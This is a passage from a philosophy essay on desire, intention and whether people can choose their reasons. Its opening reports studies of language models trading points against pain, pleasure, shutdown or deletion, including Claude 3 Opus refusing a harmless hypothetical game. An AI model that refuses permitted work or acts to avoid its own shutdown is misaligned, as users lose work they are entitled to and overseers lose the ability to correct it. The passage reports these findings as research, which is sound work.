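Four of the nine models mostly stopped picking 3 once the pain or pleasure became intense enough, but few did so consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure, while GPT-4o mini switched only for pleasure described in words. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain and almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Command R+ switched in every version of the experiment, but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it had not ranked that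 word above "extremely intense".

Some of the results probably reflect how companies train their models. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the instructions mentioned intense pleasure. In one refusal, it objected to endorsing "addictive substances or behaviors, even in a hypothetical game scenario". Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness made some models avoid all mention of pain, and that training for helpfulness made some stick to the user's goal of winning points.

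Later studies have tested whether such results form a coherent pattern. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used the same game but replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, deletion, less computing power or free time. It tested eight models with six outcomes each. In 23 of the 48 combinations, the answers depended on how severe or generous the outcome was. Only 5 combinations met the paper's standard for a coherent preference, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. The study also varied whether the game had further rounds, since a model might avoid shutdown only to earn more points later. The results didn't fit that explanation either.

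*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) asked four models to rate their own welfare. Altering the prompts without changing their meaning greatly changed the ratings. The average rating also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied the internal computations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Before it answers, the model computes a score for each possible next piece of text. If *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the scores for the digits 2 and 3, the probability of answering 2 rather than 3 is exp(*z*₂) / (exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)). This is the logit rule with a net force of *z*₂ − *z*₃, and temperature corresponds to *s*. The program uses this rule to draw the model's answer, whereas the rule is a hypothesis about how people choose.

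The researchers compared the model's internal activity when the prompt mentioned pain with its activity when the prompt mentioned pleasure, and took the average difference as a direction. When they pushed the activity along this direction, the gap between the two scores changed, and stronger pushes changed it more. This is better evidence of causal influence than choices alone, because the researchers changed an internal state directly and kept the question the same.

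It is less certain what that state represents. In these prompts, pain always went with the number 3 and pleasure with the number 2, so the direction may partly reflect which number had just appeared in the prompt. The model's choices also depended heavily on the format. It took the pleasure in 97.8 per cent of runs when the prompt gave the intensity as a number, but in only 0.25 per cent when it described the intensity in words. Gemma-2-9B is a small model from 2024, and much larger systems may behave differently.

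### What a shift in choices shows about desire

If changing one consideration and nothing else changes the probability that someone picks an option, that consideration influences the choice. We can estimate how strong its influence is by comparing it with other considerations. But this does not show that the person has a desire or aversion concerning it.

Suppose Mara's probability of going falls from 0.95 to 0.73 after she hears about the storm. She may be averse to delays, or any bad news may make her gloomy, and she tends to decline invitations when she is gloomy. A further change could help us decide between these explanations. If the railway now guarantees that the trains will run on time, and Mara believes it, an aversion to delays no longer counts against going, so her probability should return to about 0.95. A gloomy mood might well persist and keep the probability lower. For a similar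 purpose, Mikaelson and colleagues included prompts that mentioned an outcome such as shutdown but set its intensity to zero. A model that avoided 3 even then would be reacting to the mention of the outcome rather than the prospect of it.

A desire is also for an outcome, so it should persist when the outcome is described differently, as long as the person understands both descriptions. If Mara wants to meet her colleague, she should be drawn to the trip whether the invitation mentions the colleague's name or her job title. Gemma's behaviour changed almost completely between numbers and words, which is evidence against the claim that it wanted the pleasure. People are not perfectly consistent either, as the custody problem suggests, but wording rarely affects their choice of something they clearly want this much.

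Even a consistent trade-off could come from knowledge of other people's desires. A novelist may work out how much pain would make a character give up a prize, and write the scene accordingly, without being inclined to avoid that pain herself. Keeling and colleagues take seriously the possibility that their models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, and use this to imitate a human choice, without being motivated themselves. They also stress that even a model with real motivation may not feel anything. The case for feeling in animals rests partly on nervous systems and an evolutionary history similar to ours, which language models lack.

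The absence of a shift is just as easy to misread. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every intensity, so we can't tell from its answers whether it distinguished mild pain from severe pain. A strong tendency to avoid any mention of pain would have produced the same choices either way, much as a con-reason of size 2 barely changes the probability when the net force is 7. Researchers would have to make the choice closer, for example by offering far more points for picking 3, and see whether the intensity then affects it.

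## How does a desire become an intention?

Mara can want to accept the invitation more than she wants to decline it and still not have decided. She may be waiting to hear who else is speaking, or she may not feel ready to reply. Once she decides to accept, she intends to go, and this changes more than how likely she is to go.

Mara can reasonably want to give the talk and also want to hear the concert at home, even though she knows they are on the same evening. But it would be unreasonable for her to intend to do both. An intention also settles what she will do, which a desire leaves open. Once she intends to give the talk, she normally stops comparing it with the concert and starts looking up trains. So we need to know whether an intention is a new kind of state or only a desire in special circumstances.

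In 1963 Davidson thought he didn't need to treat intentions as separate states. If someone digs a pit with the intention of trapping a tiger, they want to trap one and believe the pit will help, and this desire and belief cause the digging. The phrase "the intention of trapping a tiger" need not refer to anything else. But this account leaves out intentions that nobody has acted on yet. Davidson's *Intending* (1978) begins with someone who intends to build a squirrel house but may never do anything about it, which he calls "pure intending". Here the desire and belief have caused no action, so the intention has to be a state of the person.

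Davidson also thought that the same state is present when people do act. For example, after he has written the "a" in "action", his attitude towards finishing the word is much the same as just before he started. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone who has written on the subject since has agreed that there is such a state, though they disagree about what it is.

### Intention as a judgement

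Davidson rejects the view that intending to do something is believing that one will do it. In his example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that all ten will be legible, but if they are, he has made them intentionally. In the lecture notes *Davidson on pure intending*, Speaks (2009) questions whether the man really intends to make ten copies, and one could say that he only intends to try.

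Davidson's better argument is that intending to do something and believing that one will do it rest on different reasons. A sailor intends to reef the mainsail because a squall is coming and he does not want the boat to capsize. These are reasons for reefing the sail, not evidence that he will reef it. Speaks adds the opposite case of an unwilling drug addict who believes that he will take the drug but does not intend to.

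Intending is also different from wanting. Davidson gives the example of wanting to go to London next week but not intending to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more. He proposes that a desire corresponds to a judgement that an action is desirable in some respect, while an intention is an unconditional judgement that it is desirable. He had used the same distinction to explain weakness of will.

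A person may judge that eating a sweet is desirable because of its taste but undesirable because it might be poisonous. If he eats it anyway, he has judged that the taste was enough reason to eat it and that nothing outweighed that reason.

This is harder to apply to the future, because there is no particular action to judge yet. When Mara accepts, she can't think that every possible trip to the city would be desirable, since on some of them she would arrive to find the talk cancelled. Davidson answers that she judges any such trip desirable given what she believes about the future. She does not expect the organisers to cancel, so her judgement does not cover trips on which they do.

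A person's beliefs are the background to her intention and not part of what she intends. In Davidson's example, he intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow, and he knows that he won't eat it if he isn't hungry. But "I intend to eat a hearty breakfast if I'm hungry" would describe his intention less accurately, because it leaves out that he expects to be hungry. An intention is truly conditional only when the condition gives the person a reason to act, as when someone intends to leave a party early if the music is too loud.

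Davidson's theory is strongest on the link between intentions and reasons. If an intention is the conclusion of practical reasoning, we can see why Mara's reasons for intending to go are normally just her reasons for going. We can also see why she can't intend what she thinks impossible, since no action of that kind is consistent with her beliefs.

The theory has more trouble explaining how an intention settles what to do. Davidson compares an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable so far, but people can go on deliberating after an interim report. Mara could judge that going would be best and still put off deciding until the weekend.

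Ties are another problem. Suppose two trains would suit Mara equally well. If she judges unconditionally that taking each would be desirable, she seems to intend to take both, although she knows she can take only one. If an intention instead requires a judgement that one train is better, she can't intend to take either. Yet she simply picks one. Davidson could say that when she picks the earlier train, she judges it more desirable without having a reason to, but it seems more accurate to say that she has settled the matter without judging either train better.

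Davidson allowed that we may be unable to say how an unconditional judgement differs from a desire without using the idea of intention, and he did not claim to have reduced intention to something more familiar. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, therefore reads him as treating intention as an irreducible state. On that reading, Davidson and Bratman disagree more about what intentions are for than about whether they are a distinct kind of state.

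### Intention as part of a plan

Michael Bratman begins by asking why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One answer is that deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. Another is that people have to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later ones. The organisers can't announce Mara's talk, and she can't sensibly book a hotel, until she has decided to give it.

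In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman describes the difference this makes with a trip to the Tanner library. Suppose that going to Tanner at noon is what he most wants to do. He might still be giving serious thought to taking the afternoon off and going to a concert. When noon comes, he might therefore go on deliberating instead of setting out. An intention to go to Tanner would differ from this desire in three ways:

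- It would control his conduct. If he still had the intention at noon and nothing interfered, he would go.
- It would resist reconsideration. He would stop giving serious thought to the concert unless he learned something new and relevant.
- It would feed further planning. He would think about how to get to Tanner, form an intention to take a bus, look at the timetable and settle on a particular bus.

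These functions also explain why it is unreasonable to intend incompatible things. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows he can't do both. He can reasonably have both desires. But people use intentions to build plans, and a plan they can't carry out is no use for coordinating anything. So it should be possible for a person to carry out all his intentions together if his beliefs were true. Bratman calls this "strong consistency".

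Bratman uses a pair of video games to show a surprising consequence of this requirement. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, trying in each to guide a missile into a target. He gets a reward for hitting either target. He knows he can't hit both, because the machines are linked and shut down if he is about to. Each target is hard to hit, so he reasonably tries for both to improve his chances. Through skill, he hits the first target.

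He seems to have hit the first target intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying equally hard to hit both. Having both intentions would violate strong consistency and make him irrational. Since his strategy was sensible, Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target. People can therefore do something intentionally without intending to do it, although they must intend something.

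Many people would more naturally say that the player did intend to hit the first target, and that intentions needn't always be consistent. Bratman's requirement is more convincing for plans that other decisions depend on. Nobody relies on the player to hit a particular target, but if Mara tells the organisers that she will come and tells a friend that she will be at the concert, she will let one of them down.

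Bratman's theory is strongest in explaining what people gain from having intentions as well as desires. It also handles the case of the two trains easily, since Mara needs a plan even when her reasons favour neither train. Mele (1992), in *Springs of action*, agrees that intentions motivate people differently from desires and beliefs. But we can know what intentions do without knowing what they consist of. Mintoff (2002) points out in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that someone who reduces intentions to desires and beliefs can accept everything on Bratman's list. The disagreement is about whether some combination of desires and beliefs could do everything on it.

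### Intention as a desire ready to cause action

Sinhababu argues that one can. On his account, a person intends something if three conditions hold:

1. She desires it.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make what she desires more likely.
3. If she believed that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to start behaving in that way, without any further practical reasoning.

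Mara wants to meet her colleague. She believes that the train will be at the platform on Thursday morning and that boarding it would make the meeting more likely. She intends to meet her colleague if she would also board the train without reconsidering once she believes it is there. For this to be true, her desire must be strong enough to overcome whatever counts against it, such as her dislike of the journey.

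For Sinhababu, the intention is the desire itself. The desire counts as an intention when the belief and the readiness to act are also present, much as a person counts as a passenger when she is on a train. So nothing new comes into existence when Mara makes up her mind. He limits this account to human beings and accepts that someone could build an artificial intelligence whose intentions are not made up of desires and beliefs.

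Sinhababu then explains the features on Bratman's list. Intentions control conduct because a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, is what moves people to act. Bratman's example shows only that a *desire* to go to Tanner might not get him there, but Sinhababu's conditions also require the belief and the readiness to act.

Desires can also explain further planning, because they direct attention to whatever might help to satisfy them. A person may know enough to work out how to get into her house without a key, but she draws the conclusion only when she is locked out and wants to get in. Similarly, someone who wants to go to Tanner notices that a bus would take him there, and this belief combines with his desire to form an intention to take the bus.

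Sinhababu divides resistance to reconsideration into two parts, one of which is that people don't keep reopening questions they have settled. He thinks this hardly needs explaining, since people don't usually reconsider their beliefs without a new reason either. The philosopher Michael Ridge had suggested that anyone with an intention also has a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu objects that such a desire would make people watch their own thoughts for signs of deliberation, whereas they usually just stop deliberating.

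An intention also keeps people from forming conflicting ones. Sinhababu explains this by their beliefs about what they will do. He imagines Mike, who has no wish at 8 a.m. to go to Tanner but believes that at noon he will intend to go there and will be able to. Mike won't seriously plan to be anywhere else at noon, just as he can't intend to issue a papal bull at noon if he doesn't expect to be Pope by then. His belief rules out conflicting plans just as an intention would, although he doesn't yet intend to go.

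If this is right, people should have inconsistent intentions about as rarely as they have inconsistent beliefs. Sinhababu gives the example of Tim, who intends to stay at a film from 6 to 8 and also to be at a restaurant at 7. Tim must not have noticed that he believes both that he will be at the restaurant at 7 and that he won't.

Sinhababu's most distinctive evidence is the case of Susie, whose intention to leave Robert may fail when she sees him, although she learns nothing new. If she decides that he is worth it after all, her case is what Richard Holton calls "judgment shift". According to Bratman, an intention involves a disposition not to reconsider without new and relevant information, but Susie reconsiders without any.

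Her case does not refute Bratman, because a disposition can fail on a particular occasion, as when a normally sober person gets drunk once. But Sinhababu can explain which intentions are likely to fail. A hungry man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may change his mind after one, because eating weakens his desire. Nancy Pelosi's intention to establish universal health care survived many setbacks, because her desire for it did not depend on her bodily state or on what she happened to see. Sinhababu's theory is strongest here, since Bratman's list gives us no way to predict this difference.

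Sinhababu's account is less successful in explaining why people avoid conflicting intentions. He holds that a basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line in the last second intends the ball to go in, although he knows that it probably won't. If people can intend what they don't expect to happen, their expectations can't always keep their intentions consistent. In the video games, the player wants to hit each target, believes that aiming at it will make a hit more likely, and acts on this. By Sinhababu's conditions, he seems to intend to hit both targets while knowing that he can't. Sinhababu could accept this, since he is not trying to say which intentions are rational. But he would then need something else to explain why Mara should not intend both to travel and to attend the concert.

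Sinhababu's conditions also seem to count some undecided people as having an intention. Suppose Mara has until Friday to reply. She leans towards accepting but wants to think about it more. She already has a desire and a belief that would cause her to accept if she thought the deadline had arrived. Yet she would be right to say she has not decided. Sinhababu could add that the desire and belief must be ready to move her even if she had time to think again. But this would make resistance to reconsideration part of what an intention is, as Bratman had proposed.

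### Is deciding an action?

If intentions are just desires in the right circumstances, a decision may be only the moment when one desire becomes strong enough to prevail. But people usually think of deciding as something they do. Davidson saw no reason to deny that forming an intention is an action, but he thought we learn little by calling it one. People often come to have an intention so gradually that they can't say when it happened.

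He rejected the idea that forming an intention is like making a promise to oneself. If Mara promises the organisers that she will come and then changes her mind, she owes them an explanation, but if she only intended to come, she normally owes herself nothing. A command is not a good model either, because someone can disobey a command that is still in force, whereas Mara's intention ends once she changes her mind.

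Mele argues that deciding is a momentary mental action of forming an intention. He does not think that every intention comes from a decision. A person who unlocks her office every morning intends to unlock the door, but normally she has nothing to decide. She needs to make a decision only when she is unsettled about what to do. Mele's view fits Mara's choice between two equally good trains well, because her desires don't favour either one and she has to settle the matter herself.

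But if deciding is an action, it is an unusual one. People can perform most simple actions for any reason that seems good enough to them. They will raise an arm for a dollar, even if they have no other reason to. It is much less clear that they can decide to do something merely because someone will pay them for deciding.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka illustrated this question in 1983 with a puzzle that Mele (1992) discusses at length in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. It will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once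 you have been paid.

You have an excellent reason to *intend* to drink the toxin. But tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, because drinking it can't affect whether you get the money, and you will have a good reason not to. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink it, which makes it hard to see how you could intend to. The billionaire also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or signing a contract that would penalise you for not drinking.

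Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons to act. On his view, you can't intend to do something you have no reason to do, at least if you have substantial reasons not to do it. The money is a reason to have the intention, not to do what you would intend. Heuer's *Reasons to Intend* discusses such reasons, which are called "state-given" because they favour being in a certain state.

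Some philosophers deny that there are such reasons to intend. *In defence of state‐based reasons to intend* defends them against an argument that they fail a constraint on what reasons must be able to explain. It seems odd to deny that a million dollars is a reason to want to have the intention, or to try to bring it about. The dispute is about whether the money is also a reason for which a person can directly form the intention. The puzzle suggests that it isn't, even for people who would gladly form it.

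Davidson and Sinhababu can both explain this. For Davidson, to intend to drink the toxin, you would have to judge that drinking it is desirable, and the offer doesn't make it desirable. For Sinhababu, you would need a desire that pushes you to drink. By his formula, even an enormous desire for money doesn't do this, because drinking makes no difference to your chance of being paid. Your aversion to being ill pushes you away from drinking.

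Bratman's theory leaves more to explain, because he thinks people form intentions partly for the benefits of having them. He could reply that the usual benefits come from guiding later action. An intention that you expect to abandon as soon as you are paid can't guide anything, so you haven't settled on drinking the toxin.

Smaller rewards may be easier to win. Mintoff describes a case from Howard Sobel in which someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. He gives you the nickel at once and doesn't care whether you hand over the pencil. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form this intention, even though the only consideration relevant to handing over the pencil is the slight bother of doing it. This is consistent with Kavka's conclusion, since he excluded only cases with *substantial* reasons against the action.

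If you can form such an intention, does it give you a reason to carry it out? David Gauthier thought it could be rational to carry out a commitment as long as doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so on Gauthier's test it can be rational to drink the toxin, and someone who accepts the test might be able to form the intention. Sobel compares this to magic, because intending an action makes it rational when nothing else favoured it.

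Mintoff is more sympathetic to Gauthier's approach. He points out that if you accept thirty dollars now to mow someone's lawn for the next ten weeks while the owner is away, nobody would call you irrational for mowing it. But you have made an agreement, and the owner is relying on you. These reasons to mow the lawn don't depend on your intention, and the toxin case has no similar reasons.

Mele questions whether people fail to win the money because they lack a reason to drink. He imagines Ted, who is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any non-fatal toxin near him unless he is going to drink it intentionally. Ted has no more reason to drink the toxin than anyone else, since he will be ill either way. But because he is sure he will drink it, he can settle on drinking it himself and collect the million dollars.

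If Ted can do this, Kavka was wrong to think that every intention rests on a reason to act. Other people might then fail to form the intention mainly because they are confident they won't drink the toxin, rather than because they lack a reason to drink it. These two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary life, because people expect not to drink it just when they see no reason to. But on either explanation, a reward for intending to do something is not a reason to do it.

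### Intentions in software

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned Bratman's theory into a design for software, known as the belief-desire-intention model. A program of this kind keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it has as goals, and which goals it is currently committed to achieving. If Mara used such a program to arrange her journey, it might work like this:

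1. It records that Mara has to arrive by noon on Thursday and that two trains would get her there.
2. It lists the options that would achieve the goal, in this case the 9.00 and the 9.05.
3. It selects the 9.00 and stores this choice as an intention.
4. It looks up a plan for carrying out the intention, such as reserving a seat and then paying for the ticket, and starts on the first step.
5. It checks for new information and deletes the intention if it has bought the ticket or can no longer do so. Otherwise it continues with the plan.

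The goal becomes an intention at the third step. After that, the program does not compare the two trains again each time it acts, and it ignores options that conflict with taking the 9.00. So the stored intention has the features on Bratman's list.

Designers also have to decide when the program should give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three policies. A "blindly committed" agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, so it would go on trying to book the 9.00 even after the train had sold out. A "single-minded" agent also stops when it believes success is impossible. An "open-minded" agent stops when it no longer has the goal, for example because Mara has cancelled the trip.

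The best amount of persistence depends on an agent's surroundings. In simulations by Georgeff and David Kinny, agents that seldom reconsidered did better when their surroundings changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered often did better when change was fast. This supports Bratman's claim that resisting reconsideration is useful to agents with limited time. But it does not show that human intentions are separate states, because the simulated agents were artificial and Sinhababu already accepted that artificial intentions could be separate.

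Many newer systems, including language models, have no record labelled "intentions" to inspect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines intention by what an agent's choice depends on. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if another option would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed either way.

Suppose Mara values meeting her colleague at 7 and the journey at −4, so going is worth +3 and staying at home is worth 0. If the colleague were going to visit Mara's city anyway, Mara would have the meeting either way, and staying at home would be better. So she intends the meeting. Her trip also takes the last seat on the train from another customer. If someone else were going to take that seat anyway, Mara would have just as much reason to travel, so she does not intend to deprive the customer of it.

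The test becomes more complicated when an agent has two aims. If Mara would also get a fee worth 5 to her, the trip is worth +8. If she were guaranteed the meeting even if she stayed at home, the fee would still make the trip worthwhile, and if she were guaranteed the fee, the meeting would. Testing each aim separately would therefore wrongly count neither as intended. The test gives the right answer only if we guarantee both together, because she would then do better to stay at home.

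To apply such a definition, researchers need to know what the agent values, what options it thinks it has and how it expects them to turn out. They can stipulate these in a simple game, but for a language model they have to infer them from behaviour, and different assumptions may fit the same behaviour. The definition also covers only the intention *with which* an agent acts. A program that worked out its best move afresh at every step, without settling on anything in advance, could satisfy it. Such a program would act with intentions in the sense that interested Davidson in 1963, but would have none of the plans that Bratman describes.

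## Can people choose which reason they act on?

Suppose again that the organisers offered Mara a fee, so that both the money and the chance to meet her colleague were reasons to accept. In deciding to accept, she chooses an action, as people do all the time. It is less clear whether people can also choose which of their reasons to act on, as Mara would if she chose to accept for the sake of the meeting and not for the fee.

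### Selecting an action

McGinn, in *Action as Selection*, argues that the causal theory of action leaves out something important about selecting an action. On this theory, "because" means the same thing when a bridge collapses because of a car and when a person acts because of a desire. McGinn agrees that reasons are causes, but points out that ordinary causes don't select anything. A man deciding what to have for dinner considers pizza, curry and bananas but picks sushi, and nothing like this happens when a car brings down a bridge.

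McGinn locates the difference in the desire itself. The man wants sushi *and not* pizza or curry, and this complex desire causes him to eat sushi. McGinn means that rejecting the other dishes is part of what it is to want sushi for dinner, not that the man has a separate desire against each of them.

McGinn uses this idea to improve compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if determinism is true. Compatibilists often say that an action is free if the agent's desires cause it. McGinn thinks the agent must also know of alternatives. If every desire involves rejecting alternatives, anyone who acts on a desire meets this requirement. A reflex is not free, because the person has not considered and rejected anything.

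But people often act intentionally with no alternative in mind. When Mara gets up and shuts a window without thinking about it, she wants to shut it but has not rejected anything. McGinn could say that her action is intentional but not free. In *Freedom As Determination*, he does deny that a man is free if a brain disorder stops him from ever thinking of more than one option. But Mara could easily have thought of leaving the window open, so she doesn't seem to be in that man's position. It is more plausible that people who act intentionally *would* normally reject the alternatives if they thought of them. In that case, the rejection need not be part of what they want when they act.

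Someone can consider an alternative and reject it without having an aversion to it. When Mara chooses the trip over the concert, she doesn't start wanting not to hear the concert. The man turned down the pizza because he had settled on sushi and wanted only one dinner. If the restaurant runs out of sushi, he may happily order pizza, whereas someone with an aversion to pizza would still have a reason not to. If a desire for sushi with a strength of 5 also included an aversion to pizza with a strength of 5, we would count the same preference twice when we compared the two dishes.

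McGinn is right that decisions involve selection, but selection seems to be part of the process of deciding rather than part of each desire. That process can still be causal. For example, a booking program can compare two trains and store one as its intention, with each step causing the next.

McGinn holds that people act on their strongest desire as a matter of natural law, unless something prevents them. In his example, John chooses his lunch by considering how much he will enjoy each dish, what it costs, how healthy it is and how he will look eating it. He most wants fish and chips, so he orders them. But if fish and chips are both the tastiest dish and the cheapest, McGinn's law predicts what John will order, but not whether he orders it for the taste or for the price.

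### Selecting a reason

John Searle claims in his book *Rationality in Action* (2001) that people can select their reasons too. He thinks a voter who has several reasons to vote for a candidate can act on one of them and not the others. Tuomela's (2002) review, also called *Rationality in Action*, quotes Searle's general claim that in free rational action "all effective reasons are made effective by the agent". On this view, the prospect of the fee does not move Mara to accept unless she chooses to act on it.

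Searle appeals to the experience of deliberating, in which people don't normally feel that their desires and beliefs are enough to make them decide. He calls this "the gap", and he finds similar gaps between deciding to do something and starting to do it, and between starting and finishing.

This experience is weak evidence that desires and beliefs are never sufficient causes of what people do, as Metapsychology's *Rationality in Action*, another review of the book, argues. McGinn points out that seeing something can cause people to believe it without their feeling compelled. Tuomela argues that once a person has decided and acted, her whole state of mind, including her intention, may have been a sufficient cause of her action. He still gives the agent a role, because she has to monitor and control what she is doing. Even if there were a gap between Mara's reasons and her decision, it would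 show only that she could have declined, not that she could choose between accepting for the meeting and accepting for the fee.

In an example that does not depend on the gap, Kieran Setiya might write a book for personal satisfaction, out of professional ambition or for "a fragment of immortality". He may believe that books make their authors immortal in a way, and even think this is a good reason to write one, without it being *his* reason. Setiya says that which reason he acts on is up to him, and that theories that explain action by desires and beliefs can't account for this.

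Sinhababu, who defends such a theory, considers a version of the example that is harder for him to explain. In it, the wish for immortality is Setiya's strongest desire in favour of writing the book, but Setiya writes it only for satisfaction. It is hard to see how the strongest desire could play no part in this. Setiya can't simply choose to lose the desire, or to stop believing that books outlive their authors.

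### Desires about desires

Sinhababu explains this choice as the effect of another desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a desire that a particular desire move you to act. Suppose Setiya wants to write the book for satisfaction and not for immortality. When he sees that the wish for immortality is about to move him, his second-order volition motivates him not to write for that reason. If it is strong enough, it prevents him from writing the book for any reason except satisfaction.

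Sinhababu says that this works only under three conditions:

1. The desire not to act for the wrong reasons must be strong enough. If it is too weak, the person acts for those reasons anyway, perhaps with guilt or shame.
2. The desire that she wants to act on must be strong enough to overcome, without help, whatever counts against the action.
3. She must know which desires are about to move her. Someone who strongly wants not to make sexist decisions may still make one if he doesn't realise that sexism is influencing him.

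Sinhababu gives no numbers, but we can apply his formula for motivational force to Mara. Suppose the meeting attracts her with a force of 7 and the fee with a force of 5, while the journey repels her with a force of 4. She also wants not to be moved by the fee. This desire must not count against accepting in general, because she has no objection to accepting for the sake of the meeting. We therefore have to treat accepting for the meeting and accepting for the fee as different options. This fits Korsgaard's suggestion that an agent chooses an action together with its aim.

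| Option | Mara doesn't mind which reason moves her | She wants, with a force of 6, not to be moved by the fee | The same, but the meeting attracts her with a force of only 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept for the meeting alone | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Accept for the fee alone | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Accept for both | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Mara doesn't mind which reason moves her, she accepts for both the fee and the meeting. If she wants strongly enough not to be moved by the fee, she accepts for the meeting alone, or declines if the meeting isn't attractive enough to outweigh the journey. To accept for the meeting alone, her desire not to be moved by the fee must have a force of more than 5, the force of the fee, so a larger fee would make this harder. If she doesn't notice that the fee attracts her, she won't resist it and will accept for both reasons, as in the first column.

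Sinhababu thinks people seldom choose their reasons, because they seldom have a strong enough desire to act on one reason rather than another. They cook, cross streets and chat without caring which reason moves them. When they have several reasons and no such desire, they may act on all of them, like someone who drinks whiskey both for the taste and to get drunk.

### Jane and the King

Sinhababu adds that people can't choose just any reason. Andy is drinking whiskey, and his friends offer him a hundred dollars to drink it *for the reason that* this will reduce the amount of drinkable liquid in town. He can't drink it for that reason, because he doesn't care how much drinkable liquid the town has. Searle could agree and say that people can choose only among considerations they already accept as reasons.

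Sinhababu describes someone who accepts the reason she wants to act on. The King has proposed to Jane, who is poor. She knows that his wealth is a good reason to marry him, and she considers his great kindness another. But he is old and grey, and she knows she would have politely refused him if he had been a commoner. She would love to marry him for his kindness and not for his money. She even wishes a witch could make her love kind men more, but there are no witches left.

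Jane understands her own motives perfectly and accepts that the King's kindness is a reason to marry him, but she can't make it her only reason because it doesn't attract her enough to overcome her reluctance. Wanting to care more about kindness doesn't directly make her care more. She can either refuse him or marry him partly for his money.

This is a good objection to the claim that people can choose any of the reasons they accept, but it doesn't apply to Searle's example of the voter if each of the voter's reasons would have been enough by itself. Mara is in the same position when the meeting attracts her with a force of 7. So Searle could accept what Sinhababu says about Jane and still deny that Mara needs a second-order desire to choose between her reasons.

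### Several incentives but one motive

Vogelmann (2021), in *Willing and Wanting*, gives the best argument for this denial. He describes a benevolent woman who decides to volunteer at a soup kitchen because it will relieve people's suffering. She also wants to get into university and knows that volunteering will improve her chances, but that is not why she does it. Vogelmann calls this a "multiple-incentives case", in which the agent recognises several incentives to do something but her motive corresponds to only one of them.

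One could object that her real motive must combine everything that attracts her to volunteering. Vogelmann replies that people often want motives not to be mixed in this way. Suppose you are in a loving relationship with someone rich, and you also value financial security. Your partner may want you to stay only because you love them, and not also for the money. Your partner needn't want you to stop caring about money or to forget that they are rich. Likewise, we may be grateful to someone for helping us even if she knew that she would enjoy it. These attitudes don't prove that people ever have pure motives, but it would be surprising if everyone who hoped for them were confused.

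Vogelmann uses these cases against what he and others call the "hydraulic model". In this model, as on Sinhababu's theory, desires that favour the same action combine their force, and the person takes the action with the greatest total force behind it. He adds that if a desire for something is part of what moves a person to act, her action aims at that thing. Together, the model and this premise imply that the volunteer's action aims at getting into university as well as at relieving suffering. Vogelmann concludes that the model is false because the action aims only at relieving suffering.

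Davidson could reply that only the benevolent desire caused her to volunteer. But it is unclear why the other desire had no effect, since she was aware of it and it favoured the same action. Vogelmann compares this reply to explaining that some of a ship's engines were not working by pointing out that they did not move the ship.

He also argues that such a reply would separate what moves the volunteer from what she judges best. He gives no numbers, but suppose that relieving suffering attracts her with a force of 6 and improving her chances of getting into university with a force of 3. Volunteering then clashes with volleyball practice, which attracts her with a force of 7. Considering everything, she should judge volunteering better, by 9 to 7. But if her desire for university has no effect, she goes to practice, by 7 to 6. If the clash causes that desire to take effect, she volunteers,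 but no longer only for the sake of others.

Sinhababu could accept this result when the volunteer has a second-order desire. If she strongly desires not to help for selfish reasons, that desire counts along with her others and could be enough to explain why she goes to volleyball instead. But leaving people without help because her motives might not be pure would be an odd sort of benevolence.

### Is the will a capacity of its own?

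Vogelmann concludes that people must be able to set the goals of their actions themselves, and he calls this capacity the will. McGinn, in *Action Explanation*, also says that beliefs and desires influence the will but do not constitute it, though he regards the will as a mystery. Vogelmann defines it as the capacity to settle, by reasoning, whether to do something. The result is an intention, a plan with a goal and a way of reaching it. The volunteer adopts a plan whose only goal is to relieve suffering, although she knows that the same plan will help her get into university.

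An old objection by Gilbert Ryle may seem to apply here. If an action is voluntary because an act of will causes it, we can ask whether the act of will is itself voluntary. If it is, an earlier act of will must have caused it, and so on without end. If it isn't, it is hard to see how the action it causes could be voluntary. Vogelmann replies that he doesn't use the will to explain what makes actions voluntary. He also says that reasoning about what to do is something a person does, but need not be a further action done for a reason.

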